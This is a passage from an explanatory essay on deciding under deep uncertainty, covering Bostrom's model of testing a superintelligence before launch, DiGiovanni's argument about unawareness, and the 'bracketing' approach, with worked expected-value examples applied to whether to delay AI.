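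Bostrom applies this idea to the launch of superintelligence. Developers would keep testing the system rather than fix a launch date, launching it if the results were good and continuing to work on it if they were bad. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe fails a given test 20 per cent of the time. Developers can easily identify a terrible system with such tests, but they can't easily distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. If both risk levels were equally likely at the start and the system passed three tests while its risk stayed the same, the chance that it had the lower risk would rise only from 50 to 59 per cent.

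Waiting can also destroy options. People who die during a pause can't benefit from what others learn, and a temporary ban may become permanent. Bostrom suggests this could happen without anyone planning it, if the people in charge postponed the launch each time the date arrived.

Research may establish what a slowdown would do over the next few years without making its eventual value any clearer, because nobody gets feedback on the very long run.

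### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni published a series of essays on a deeper obstacle, which he calls unawareness. Calculating an expected value requires a list of the possible outcomes, but we have never thought of some of the outcomes that matter and can describe others only vaguely.

Suppose the outcomes we have thought of account for 90 per cent of the probability and are worth 100 units on average. The remaining 10 per cent covers everything else, which might be worth anything from minus 2,000 to 2,000 on average:

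Lowest expected value = (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × −2,000) = −110

Highest expected value = (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 2,000) = 290

Everything we know favors the action, but the range still includes zero. We could get a clear answer by assuming that the unknown outcomes average out, as they do in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni doubts that this assumption is justified, because the possibilities people have noticed are not a random sample of all possibilities.

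His argument may also undermine the other responses. An action that is robust across every scenario we have considered may fail in others, and we can't know how much research remains if we don't know what we have missed.

Defenders of acting on best guesses can reply that people always face unforeseen possibilities and still make good decisions. Nobody who fitted the first smoke alarm could list every way a house might catch fire. If our judgment is even slightly better than chance, using it should beat ignoring it. This reply is strong for fires, because people can count the lives alarms save, but much weaker for the far future, where nobody has a track record showing that our judgment is better than chance.

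### Setting aside effects we can't assess

Another response is to leave out the effects we can't assess and decide based on the rest. Alan Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, considers a version of this in which we judge actions by their short-term consequences, described in fairly general terms. In 2025, Sylvester Kollin, DiGiovanni and two colleagues developed a related approach called bracketing. If a donor is clueless about how bed nets affect the far future but knows that they protect children now, she can set the far future aside and buy the nets.

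Bracketing gives most people the answer they want about the two charities. But it requires someone who thinks the far future matters most to decide without considering it, even though the unknown effects they leave out will still occur and may be large.

The answer can also depend on how we group the effects. Suppose an action gives one person 10 units, harms one of two villages by 100 and helps the other by 50, but nobody knows which village will be harmed. The effect on each village is unclear, so we might set both aside and go ahead. But together the villages are certain to lose 50 units, which is more than the person gains. A careful rule would have us consider the villages together, but in more complicated cases different groupings can lead to opposite answers.

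If we set aside the far future and consider only people alive today, the question about AI becomes much like the one in Bostrom's 2026 paper. Delaying AI means more people die of disease and old age, but launching it recklessly might kill everyone. We would still have to estimate how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research can reduce the danger.
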